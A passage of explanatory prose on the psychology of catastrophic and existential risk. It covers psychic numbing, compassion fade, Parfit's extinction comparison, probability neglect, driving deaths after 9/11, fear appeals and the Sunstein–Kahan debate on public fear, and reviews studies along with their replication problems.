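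People also respond to proportions. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. In another experiment that Slovic describes, one group of students supported an airport safety measure that would save 85% of 150 lives more strongly than another group supported one that would save 150 lives. People easily recognise a high percentage as good, but find it hard to judge how good saving 150 lives is.

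A stronger claim is that people feel less for many victims than for one. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked Swedish students to help a starving seven-year-old girl called Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both. When the donations were hypothetical, students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together. When they gave their own earnings, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. This second difference is weak evidence because it is significant only by a one-tailed test (the two-tailed p-value is about 0.10). The students also reported warmer feelings about giving to one child than to two.

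Psychologists disagree about why compassion might fade. Some think crowds never arouse much feeling, because people form a clearer impression of an individual than of a group. Others think people sense how painful or demanding it would be to care about so many, and suppress the feeling. If the first explanation is right, someone who feels nothing about eight billion deaths will achieve little by trying harder to feel, but if the second is right, they may feel more once caring seems less demanding.

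### What larger studies have left standing

Repeats of this research have had mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the experiments on proportions with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. Both repeats of one experiment showed numbing, but all three repeats of the other showed the opposite, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk.

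The advantage of a single victim is less certain. In a well-known Israeli experiment, people had stronger feelings and gave more when they saw one named child who needed an expensive drug than when they saw eight. A close repeat with 1,835 Americans found no such difference. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also reports no difference between appeals for one person and for many. By contrast, the meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) pooled 41 studies with 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims received less help. But pooling studies doesn't correct for those that were never published. When researchers made this correction to an earlier collection of results on identified victims, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

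These doubts affect a finding that critics of analysis often cite. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at an American university $5 each and invited them to give some of it to a charity. Half of them first read that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

| Average donation | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
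| To a named girl with a photograph | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| To victims described by statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating sympathy for a crowd. However, FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* records a failed replication, which found no preference for identified victims. If people don't have that preference, the lesson has no bias to correct.

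The more modest claim, that concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, has held up better. In the American repeat of the Israeli experiment, people offered about $3 whether one child or eight would die. The $5 limit left them little room to offer more, but they also reported no more distress or sympathy for the eight, and the limit didn't apply to those ratings.

People notice numbers when they can compare them. In one version of the Israeli research, when people chose between giving to one of the eight children and giving to the other seven, 69% chose the seven. *When is more better* (2005) attributes insensitivity to size partly to judging things separately, relying on feeling, and not knowing what counts as a large amount. All three problems are at their worst when someone is asked how bad a war that kills a billion people would be. Comparing it with a war that kills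 ten million should help.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

In the best-known comparison of this kind, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% mattered far more than the difference between peace and 99%, because only extinction would end humanity's future, but he predicted that most people would disagree.

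In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that prediction on 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced the war with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes, and 83% of the control group ranked no catastrophe best, 80% dead second and 100% dead worst. Those who gave this ranking then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

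Other groups read altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it sterilized people instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it recovered, but would have none if everyone died. A fourth read that survivors would eventually recover and that their descendants would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every way. The team repeated all five versions with 855 Americans.

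| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people (control) | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues give two reasons for the low figures in the control groups. People focus on the deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and they forget about the future. The evidence that they forget about the future is stronger, because the reminder worked in both countries. The evidence about feeling for the victims comes from the zebra and sterilisation versions, and sterilisation had no statistically significant effect in the United States. These versions also changed more than how strongly people felt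 for the victims. For example, people may care whether a species of zebra survives but care little how many zebras there are, in which case only extinction would matter much to them.

The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, which more people did after the reminder. Counting all British participants lowers the figures to 19% for the control group, 39% for the reminder group and 67% for the utopia group, but the pattern stays the same.

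A reminder that changes so many answers may have helped people think, or it may have shown them what the researchers consider important. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert describes ordinary people's views on the question as relatively unstable, probably because the question is hard and most have thought little about it. Their answers may depend on whatever they thought of last. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who have thought about the future would change their answers back if reminded of the victims' fear and pain.

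The utopia version changes the facts, so a person can reasonably say that extinction is uniquely bad if it destroys a paradise but not if it destroys an ordinary future. Among University of Oxford students, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad was 37% in the control group and 77% with a utopian future. Among people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause, it was 86% even without the utopia. Most of them had probably met Parfit's argument before, so it is unclear whether this judgement led them to the cause or came from it.

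People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were slightly more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The paper's coefficients, 0.15 in Britain and 0.21 in the United States, imply that each step up in score multiplied the odds by about 1.2. (The paper prints an odds ratio of 1.6 for Britain, which doesn't fit its coefficient and may be a misprint for 1.16.) Schubert and colleagues suggest that deliberation may lead people towards Parfit's view, but reflective people may also differ in education or in the philosophy they have read.

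### The arithmetic for eight billion people

Both answers to Parfit's question are consistent with the arithmetic. If 8 billion people are alive, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone causes 1.6 billion more. If only deaths count, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is four times as bad as the step from 80% dead to extinction. With Parfit's original figure of 99%, the first step is 99 times as bad as the second.

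Counting future lives reverses the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) people could live in the future. If survivors of the smaller catastrophe would certainly recover, only extinction would prevent those lives.

| What counts as a loss | From no catastrophe to 80% dead | From 80% dead to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 6.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
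| Deaths and future lives that never happen | 6.4 billion | About 10 million billion |

On the second count, the step to extinction is about 1.6 million times as bad as the step before it. It doesn't take anything like Bostrom's figure to tip the balance. If F is the number of future lives, and w is the weight a person gives each of them compared with a death today, extinction is uniquely bad when:

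1.6 billion + w × F > 6.4 billion

This simplifies to w × F > 4.8 billion. If future lives get full weight, the inequality holds when there are more than 4.8 billion of them. The 1.6 billion survivors would produce that many in under two centuries at today's birth rate, even if their population never grew. If Bostrom's figure is right, the inequality holds even when a future life gets only about a two-millionth of the weight of a present one.

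If w is zero, future lives count for nothing, however many there are. The reversal therefore depends on the assumption that creating happy people makes the world better, so that their never existing is a loss. Many people doubt this. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

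A person can reject that assumption and still think extinction is uniquely bad. They might think it would make thousands of years of human effort pointless, or that each generation has a duty to pass the world on. The arithmetic leaves out such reasons unless the person adds a value for them.

The chance of recovery matters as much as the value of future lives. Suppose survivors of a catastrophe that kills 80% of people have a probability r of recovering, and that failure to recover loses the same future as extinction. The catastrophe then causes 6.4 billion deaths and an expected loss of a (1 − r) share of the future. Extinction adds 1.6 billion deaths and the loss of the remaining r share. If the future is very large, extinction is uniquely bad only when r is above one half. Someone who thinks the survivors would probably never recover can therefore value future lives as highly as Parfit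 did and still answer like the control group.

### Likely, terrible and not the top priority

Even people who consider extinction both bad and fairly likely may not want governments to make preventing it their top priority. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans and 143 people in China. About 69% of the Americans and 70% of those in China said that human extinction within the next century would be bad. The median estimate of its likelihood was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, although the difference was not statistically significant.

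The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants gave a figure higher than their own estimate of the chance of extinction, which implies that they did not think it likely enough to be the highest priority.

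Yet 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. Given the two figures, at least a third of the sample must have both agreed with this statement and given an answer that implied the opposite. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues against each other, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. As in the charity experiments, people answered differently when they could see the alternatives.

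Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would need to be to deserve top priority. The comparison was meant to make the scale of extinction obvious. It lowered the median likelihood at which people would give extinction top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how they would divide resources between extinction and other issues.

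Even the lower figure shows limited sensitivity to scale. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who multiplies deaths by probability and requires a 10% chance before prioritizing the city should require only about a 0.001% chance for the world.

The other experiment tested analytic training directly. Half of 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences. One exercise was about a volcano that would probably not erupt but was still worth preparing for. About 85% of the trained group got at least two of three practice problems right, and the researchers then told them to use the method for the remaining questions.

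| Median answer or average rating | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of extinction this century | 12% | 5% |
| Likelihood required for top priority | 22% | 20% |
| Priority of extinction over other issues, from −3 to +3 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The training barely changed the required likelihood or the priority. Its only clear effect was to lower people's estimates of likelihood, which it was not designed to change. As a result, the share of people who thought extinction too unlikely to come first rose from 61% to 77%. It is unclear why the estimates fell, but people may have thought more carefully, or the examples of unlikely disasters may have made small numbers seem appropriate. The lower estimate matches what other Americans in the research gave without training.

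Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. The untrained group in this experiment leaned towards other issues (an average of −0.68), while the untreated group in the city experiment leaned towards extinction (+0.54 on the same scale). The samples and the preceding questions differed, but the gap between the two groups was much larger than the effect of either lesson.

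Another possibility is that the training taught people to multiply without settling what they should count. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people over a century amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year. Heart disease and strokes kill nearly 20 million people a year. Someone who counts only deaths can therefore apply the method correctly and still put healthcare first, especially if they also think governments know better how to prevent heart attacks than extinction. The reminder about the future changed more minds than the lesson because it gave people something besides deaths to count. After a short course in expected value, people still have to decide whether future lives matter and how much a government could reduce the risk.

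### Emotion as a guide to value

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether feelings can help people judge how bad a catastrophe would be. Slovic argues that information has no meaning for people, and doesn't move them to act, unless it arouses feeling. His main example is the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed about 800,000 people in 100 days. Governments knew what was happening, and the UN commander believed that 5,500 more soldiers could have saved tens of thousands of lives, but other countries sent help far too late. Slovic's view has some support from the brain-damaged card players who understood the game and still went bankrupt.

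The best reply to Slovic is that people often act on numbers that don't move them. Laws and professional standards require engineers to design dams for floods that no one alive has seen, and engineers do so without grieving for the people who would drown. People may need feeling to care about drowning at all, but that feeling doesn't have to grow with the number of victims. Slovic largely accepts this. He concludes that moral feelings are too unreliable to prevent genocide, and calls for laws and institutions that would compel a response.

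In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that sympathy, indignation and a sense of responsibility can reveal moral facts that a calculation omits. She opposes the view, which she associates with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that public emotion about risk is mainly a source of error. Suppose two chemical plants are each expected to kill ten people, but one threatens workers who accepted the job for good pay and the other threatens a poor village that had no say. Indignation about the village draws attention to a moral difference that the expected deaths leave out. Nuclear weapons raise the same issue on a larger scale, because a few governments impose the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

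But emotions can conflict. An engineer may be proud of a plant that villagers dread, and neither feeling shows who is right. Roeser answers that people should examine their emotions critically and use sympathy to see past their own interests. That is sensible, but it means relying on reasons as well as feelings. Indignation is also a poor measure of how large a danger is, because a person may be as angry about a danger to one village as about a danger to every village on earth.

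Two twentieth-century German philosophers thought that people feel too little about the largest dangers and have a duty to change this. Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb, argued that people can now produce far more than they can imagine, and that they can mourn one victim but not a hundred thousand. He wanted them to stretch their imagination and find the courage to be afraid. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that people often learn what they value only when they picture losing it. He thought they must first imagine the distant effects of technology and then summon a fear to match, because dangers to future generations don't frighten anyone by themselves. When the survival of humanity is at stake, he would give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones.

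Anders and Jonas were mainly concerned with what people stand to lose. Imagining disasters and feeling afraid can both inflate estimates of probability, but a person can write down a probability before trying to imagine the loss. A harder problem for Jonas is that frightening forecasts can support opposite choices. Someone who imagines an engineered pandemic may want to stop research on dangerous viruses, while someone who imagines a natural pandemic may want that research to continue. Fear helps both of them understand what is at stake, but it doesn't help them decide which danger to accept.

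Others trust feeling much less when the numbers are large. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out a few people and leaves the rest in the dark. He recommends a cooler concern for others, guided by reasoning. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene compares moral thinking to a camera. Gut reactions are like automatic settings, which work well in familiar situations. Deliberate reasoning is like manual mode, which people need for unfamiliar problems, and human extinction is extremely unfamiliar.

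The failed replications weaken some of the evidence for Bloom's view, since he relies on research in which one named child attracted more help than eight. But they don't show that empathy is a good guide, because people who offer the same amount for one child as for eight are ignoring seven children. The stronger objection to both Bloom and Greene is that reasoning has to start from values it can't supply by itself. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are given full weight, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives. By that calculation, it would be better to let 9,000 people die today than to give up this reduction in risk, which is too small for anyone to measure.

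Most people would recoil from that conclusion. Greene could correctly say that human intuitions never developed to handle such numbers. But nobody has practice estimating changes of one part in a million million either, so the calculation deserves no more automatic trust than that reaction.

People seem to be better at feeling that something is bad than at feeling how much worse a larger version would be, so it makes sense to let emotion help decide what matters and to use arithmetic to add it up. A person comparing two catastrophes could write down the deaths in each, the chance that survivors would recover, the weight they give to future lives, and any wrong that the total leaves out, such as a lack of consent. If the result appals them, they can look for the entry that led to it. Someone who refuses to sacrifice the 9,000 may find that they never gave future lives full weight, or that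 they don't believe anyone can know a probability that small.

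## Choosing what to do about a frightening risk

After estimating how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, a person still has to choose what to do about it. A good choice uses both estimates, but frightened people often act on the severity and forget the probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the example of residents near an abandoned waste site who suspect it is making them ill. Officials tell them the chance of this is extremely low, but the residents are not reassured.

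### Paying almost the same for 1% and 99%

The best-known evidence of probability neglect comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked some people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of losing $20.

| Median payment to avoid the experiment | 1% chance of the harm | 99% chance of the harm |
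|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Suppose one person had given both answers about the shock. If avoiding a 99% chance of the shock is worth $10, a certain shock is as bad as losing about $10.10, and a 1% chance has an expected loss of about 10 cents. The $7 answer is roughly 70 times that. If avoiding a 1% chance really is worth $7, a certain shock is as bad as losing $700, and the person should pay $693 to avoid a 99% chance. Aversion to risk can justify paying more than the expected loss, but hardly 70 times as much to avoid a harm of about $10.

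When a budget is limited, the same pattern can lead to avoidable deaths. If two threats would each kill 10,000 people, and one has a 1% chance of happening and the other a 99% chance, the expected deaths are 100 and 9,900. A government that spent in the same proportions as the people facing the shock might pay $700 million to remove the first threat and $1 billion to remove the second. That is $7 million for each expected death prevented in the first case and about $101,000 in the second.

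Rottenstreich and Hsee's evidence is less secure than its fame suggests. In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they were certain to get what they chose, 35% preferred the kiss, but 70% did when they had a 1% chance of getting it, suggesting that long odds reduced the kiss's appeal less than the money's. FORRT's entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* records a failed replication with 7,218 participants, in which 51% preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. That replication did not test the shock.

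In an experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Among students who read a plain description of the cancer, raising the risk tenfold raised the average payment from $71 to $194, less than three times as much. Among those who read a gruesome description, it raised the average from $133 to $241. The second group responded less to the change in probability, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

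People also handle small probabilities badly when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered about the same insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. He suggests that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", which can lead them to do too little as well as too much. In another study he cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, the chance is about 1%. A 0.5% yearly chance of nuclear war may seem just as negligible, but over 80 years the chance is about 33%.

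### How emotion changes the weighing of odds

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) compared emotional and unemotional choices in the same people. Students said how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss or insomnia. They then chose between drugs that each had some chance of a side effect, and between gambles in which they could lose the amounts they had named instead. For a student who would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia, a 15% chance of fever became a 15% chance of losing 20 francs, and a 10% chance of insomnia became a 10% chance of losing 25.

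In the last of three studies, 96 students picked the option with the smaller expected loss in 72% of choices between monetary gambles, but in only 57% of choices between drugs. They had to click on boxes to see each outcome and probability. They looked at outcomes and probabilities equally often for the gambles, but looked at probabilities less often than side effects for the drugs. A rule that ignores probability and avoids the worse outcome best described how 76% of the students chose between drugs, and how 21% chose between gambles.

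The students may not have ignored probability. A model in which they gave it less weight fitted their drug choices about as well as one in which they ignored it. They may also have had good reasons to fear memory loss that weren't reflected in the prices, in which case some of their apparent mistakes were reasonable choices.

In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues told some of 153 students to choose as fast as possible and others to take their time. Hurrying did not widen the gap between drug choices and money choices, as it might have if emotion left people with too little attention for the odds. People who take longer over a frightening decision may therefore still neglect the odds, unless they use the time to look at them.

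Thinking about someone else may help more. In *A pandemic-related affect gap in risky decisions for self and others*, Makani, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found the same gap when the outcomes were experiences from the COVID pandemic, such as being unable to gather in groups. In their second experiment, people chose the option with the better expected value more often for another person than for themselves. An earlier study of students choosing between drugs found no significant difference in the size of the gap between choices for oneself and choices for others, so the benefit may not extend to every kind of choice.

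### Driving instead of flying

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Passenger miles in October were 20% lower than a year earlier. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argued that some of these people drove instead and died on the road. Americans did drive more over the following year, and at first the increase was largest on the rural interstate highways that people use for long journeys. Traffic there had been growing about 1% a year, but grew 5.2% in the three months after the attacks.

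To estimate the extra deaths, Gigerenzer calculated the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine to each month's average because the figures for early 2001 had been slightly higher. From October 2001 to September 2002, the country had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. A fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so he estimated 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four flights. Traffic and fatal crashes returned to normal after a year.

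The size of the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. For October to December 2001 alone, Gigerenzer's method gives 317 extra fatal crashes, or about 336 deaths. In his first paper, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he estimated 353 deaths for the same months. Sivak and Flannagan, in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, based their estimate of 1,018 on the change in road deaths between 2000 and the first eight months of 2001. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, in *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), controlled for weather and other conditions and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, or about 980 over three months.

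Researchers also disagree about the cause. A critique subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* argues that Gigerenzer's design could not test his hypothesis. The ecological fallacy means drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. No one can tell from national figures on flights, miles and deaths whether the people who died had given up a flight. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) found that deaths rose only in the Northeast, near New York, and attributed the rise to stress making people drive worse.

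Both explanations are probably partly true. Driving increased most in states with many miles of highway per inhabitant, including some far from New York, which fits Gigerenzer's account. But deaths per mile driven also rose, so people may have been driving less carefully. New airport security checks also made flying slower, which gave travellers a reason to drive unrelated to dread. Fear therefore probably caused many deaths, but nobody knows how many.

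The harm also depended on what people could do instead. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid's commuter trains in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) found in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that after the London bombings of July 2005, people used the Underground less and the rate of bicycle accidents increased.

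Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight. A 600-mile drive is then 50 times as dangerous as the flight it replaces, so flying would have had to become 50 times riskier before driving was the safer choice. A traveller in October 2001 could reasonably have worried about more hijackings, but probably not enough of them to make flying that much riskier. Some people accepted that the danger was small but still refused to fly because they expected to be frightened the whole way. Hours of fear do matter, but they have to be weighed against the danger of driving.

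### Choosing without feeling

Fear can lead people to choose the more dangerous journey, but the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that choosing without feeling also leads to poor decisions. Under his somatic marker hypothesis, bodily reactions to past outcomes, such as a tightening stomach, become linked to the choices that led to those outcomes. When a person faces a similar choice, the reaction returns, or the brain simulates it, and steers them towards some options and away from others before they have analysed them all.

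Damasio describes a patient with damage to the prefrontal cortex who drove on icy roads to an appointment. Other drivers hit a patch of ice, braked in panic and skidded, but the patient calmly followed the correct procedure and drove on. The next day, Damasio offered him a choice of two dates for his next visit. The patient listed reasons for and against each date for nearly half an hour, then agreed at once when Damasio picked one. He did well when he could follow a clear rule, but had trouble deciding which considerations mattered.

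The main experimental evidence is the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game with four decks in which such patients went bankrupt. Ten cards from a bad deck lose $250 overall, while ten from a good deck gain $250. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

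Critics doubt that the task measures what Damasio's team thought:

- Healthy players may know more than they first appeared to. Maia and McClelland (2004) asked more detailed questions during the game, and found that players who chose well could usually report which decks were better.
- The patients may have trouble unlearning a first impression. The bad decks begin with several large wins, so players have to change their minds about them. When Fellows and Farah (2005) reordered the cards so that losses came early, patients with this kind of damage played as well as healthy people.
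- The skin response may reflect the size of the stakes rather than warn of a bad choice. Tomb, Hauser and colleagues (2002) changed the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, and the stronger responses then came before players drew from the good decks.

These results don't rule out Damasio's broader claim that people need feeling to choose well, but they make the card game weaker evidence for it. Somatic markers would also have to come from feedback, and while players get feedback after every card, nobody has had any about extinction.

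Damasio also took part in a study that found an advantage in feeling less, *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people $20 and 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss. A losing bet cost the dollar, and a winning one returned $2.50. Each bet therefore returned $1.25 on average, and someone who bet every time had only about a 13% chance of ending with less than $20.

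| Group | People | Rounds in which they bet | Bets after a losing round | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to brain areas involved in emotion | 15 | 84% | 85% | $25.70 |
| Healthy | 19 | 58% | 41% | $22.80 |
| Damage to other brain areas | 7 | 61% | 37% | $20.07 |

The healthy players often stopped betting after a loss, although one toss doesn't affect the next. The patients kept betting, which paid off because each bet was a good one.

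The groups were small, and the later studies were related experiments rather than large independent repeats. *The dark side of emotion in decision-making* (Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara, 2005) reported that people dependent on drugs or alcohol also earned more at this task than healthy players. De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010) found that two patients with damage to the amygdala, which helps to produce fear, did not give possible losses more weight than equal gains, as people usually do. Together, the three studies suggest that emotion can make people too cautious about small, favourable gambles. But a willingness to keep betting is not a virtue when the possible loss is human extinction, which, unlike the loss of a dollar, is irreversible.

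### When fear leads to action

Fear can also get people to take precautions they would otherwise put off. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein recommends drawing attention to a vivid worst case when people are neglecting a serious danger. Whether this works depends on what people can do about the danger. Most of the evidence concerns fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into protecting their health.

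In an early experiment, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) urged Yale students to get a tetanus injection. Some students read a frightening booklet with gruesome details, and others read a milder one. Students who read the frightening booklet were about as likely to get the injection as those who read the milder one. But some students also received a map showing the health centre and suggestions for fitting a visit into their week. About 28% of these students got the injection, compared with 3% of those who received only a booklet.

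In Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992), people who receive a warning first judge the threat, meaning how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the warning. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. People who think they can do something useful try to control the danger. Those who don't try to control their fear instead, for example by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

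Reviews of the experiments find modest average effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found a correlation of 0.15 between the strength of an appeal and behaviour. Strong appeals changed behaviour most when paired with high-efficacy messages, which tell people they can act effectively, and produced the most defensiveness when paired with low-efficacy messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples of more than 27,000 people in total. Fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put a typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages that told people they could act effectively and 0.21 for those that didn't. The review found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

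Other researchers think this conclusion is too favourable. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only the handful of experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, object to treating changes in attitudes and intentions as evidence that fear appeals work, and point out that including advice in a message doesn't guarantee that readers feel able to follow it. The two sides disagree about whether fear without efficacy has a small effect or none, but both find that fear works better when people believe they can act.

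This is a problem for anyone using fear to get people to act on catastrophic risk. A student can get an injection in an afternoon, but can only add slightly to many other people's efforts to prevent a nuclear war, which may not feel like efficacy. Some viewers of *The Day After* came away more frightened and feeling less able to prevent a war, as Witte's model would predict. Roniger's fearful article did raise support for a pause in AI development, but agreeing with a policy in a survey takes much less effort than working for it.

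If the model applies to these risks, someone who wants to act on their fear should find a specific task before trying to feel more afraid. For example, they could ask a local hospital whether it has enough masks for a serious outbreak. Unlike "do something about pandemics", this tells them what to do, and they can find out whether it worked.

### Whether public fear is a mistake

Governments have to decide how far to follow their citizens' fears. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that terrorists exploit probability neglect, because an attack can cause fear far greater than the danger that remains. He wants officials to resist public demands that rest on such fear, and favours giving more authority to politically insulated experts who compare costs and benefits.

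The law professor Dan Kahan and his co-authors think this misunderstands what people fear. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan calls Sunstein's view the "irrational weigher" model because it treats people as trying and failing to weigh costs and benefits. The rival "rational weigher" model assumes that people mostly succeed. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues instead propose "cultural cognition", in which people's views of a good society shape what they see as dangerous. Someone who values self-reliance may fear being unarmed during a burglary, while someone who associates guns with domination may fear accidents and murders. Telling them the number of deaths may not settle much, because they also disagree about what kind of society to live in.

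In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a form of bounded rationality, the limited and error-prone reasoning he had described all along. In his view, people pick up beliefs about danger from those around them, and their values bias how they read the evidence. He accepted that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values, but not to their factual mistakes. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews pervade experts' assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out dismissing public fears as products of bounded rationality.

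Sunstein is right that values can't change the probability of a nuclear accident. If two groups give different probabilities because they hold different values, at least one of them is wrong. But Kahan and his colleagues are right that correcting the probability may not address the real objection. A person might oppose a dangerous AI project partly because they expect a catastrophe and partly because a few companies are imposing the risk on everyone else. To separate these reasons, they can ask whether they would still object if the probability were a hundred times lower. If they would, no safety study will resolve their objection, and it is better to state it openly than to defend it with an inflated probability.

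In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan and his co-authors concede that Sunstein's programme may have one good defence, which is that if experts discuss only costs and benefits, people can agree on a rule without fighting over whose way of life the law endorses. But they object that this separates the law from citizens' ideas of an ideal society.

### A check before acting

A person can guard against both panic and indifference by writing down the probability, the severity, the effect of the action and the harm done by the precaution separately. The expected benefit of acting is then:

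benefit = (P<sub>0</sub> × S<sub>0</sub>) − (P<sub>1</sub> × S<sub>1</sub>) − H

P<sub>0</sub> and S<sub>0</sub> are the probability and severity of the harm if nobody acts, P<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>1</sub> are their values after the precaution, and H is the expected harm from the precaution itself.

As an invented example, a government is considering whether to close its laboratories that study dangerous viruses.

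| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| How likely is the harm without action? | A 1% chance of a pandemic from a laboratory accident in the next decade |
| How bad would it be? | 10 million deaths, so 100,000 expected deaths |
| What would the action change? | Closing the laboratories lowers the chance to 0.4%, which prevents 60,000 expected deaths |
| What harm would the precaution do? | Without the research, a natural pandemic with a 5% chance of happening would kill a million more people, which adds 50,000 expected deaths |

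Closing the laboratories would save 10,000 lives on average, far fewer than the 10 million that someone picturing the accident has in mind. People tend to forget the fourth question, about the harm a precaution can cause. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention money lost by hastily changing investments, the added danger of driving, and children who miss Halloween because of extremely rare reports of razor blades in sweets.

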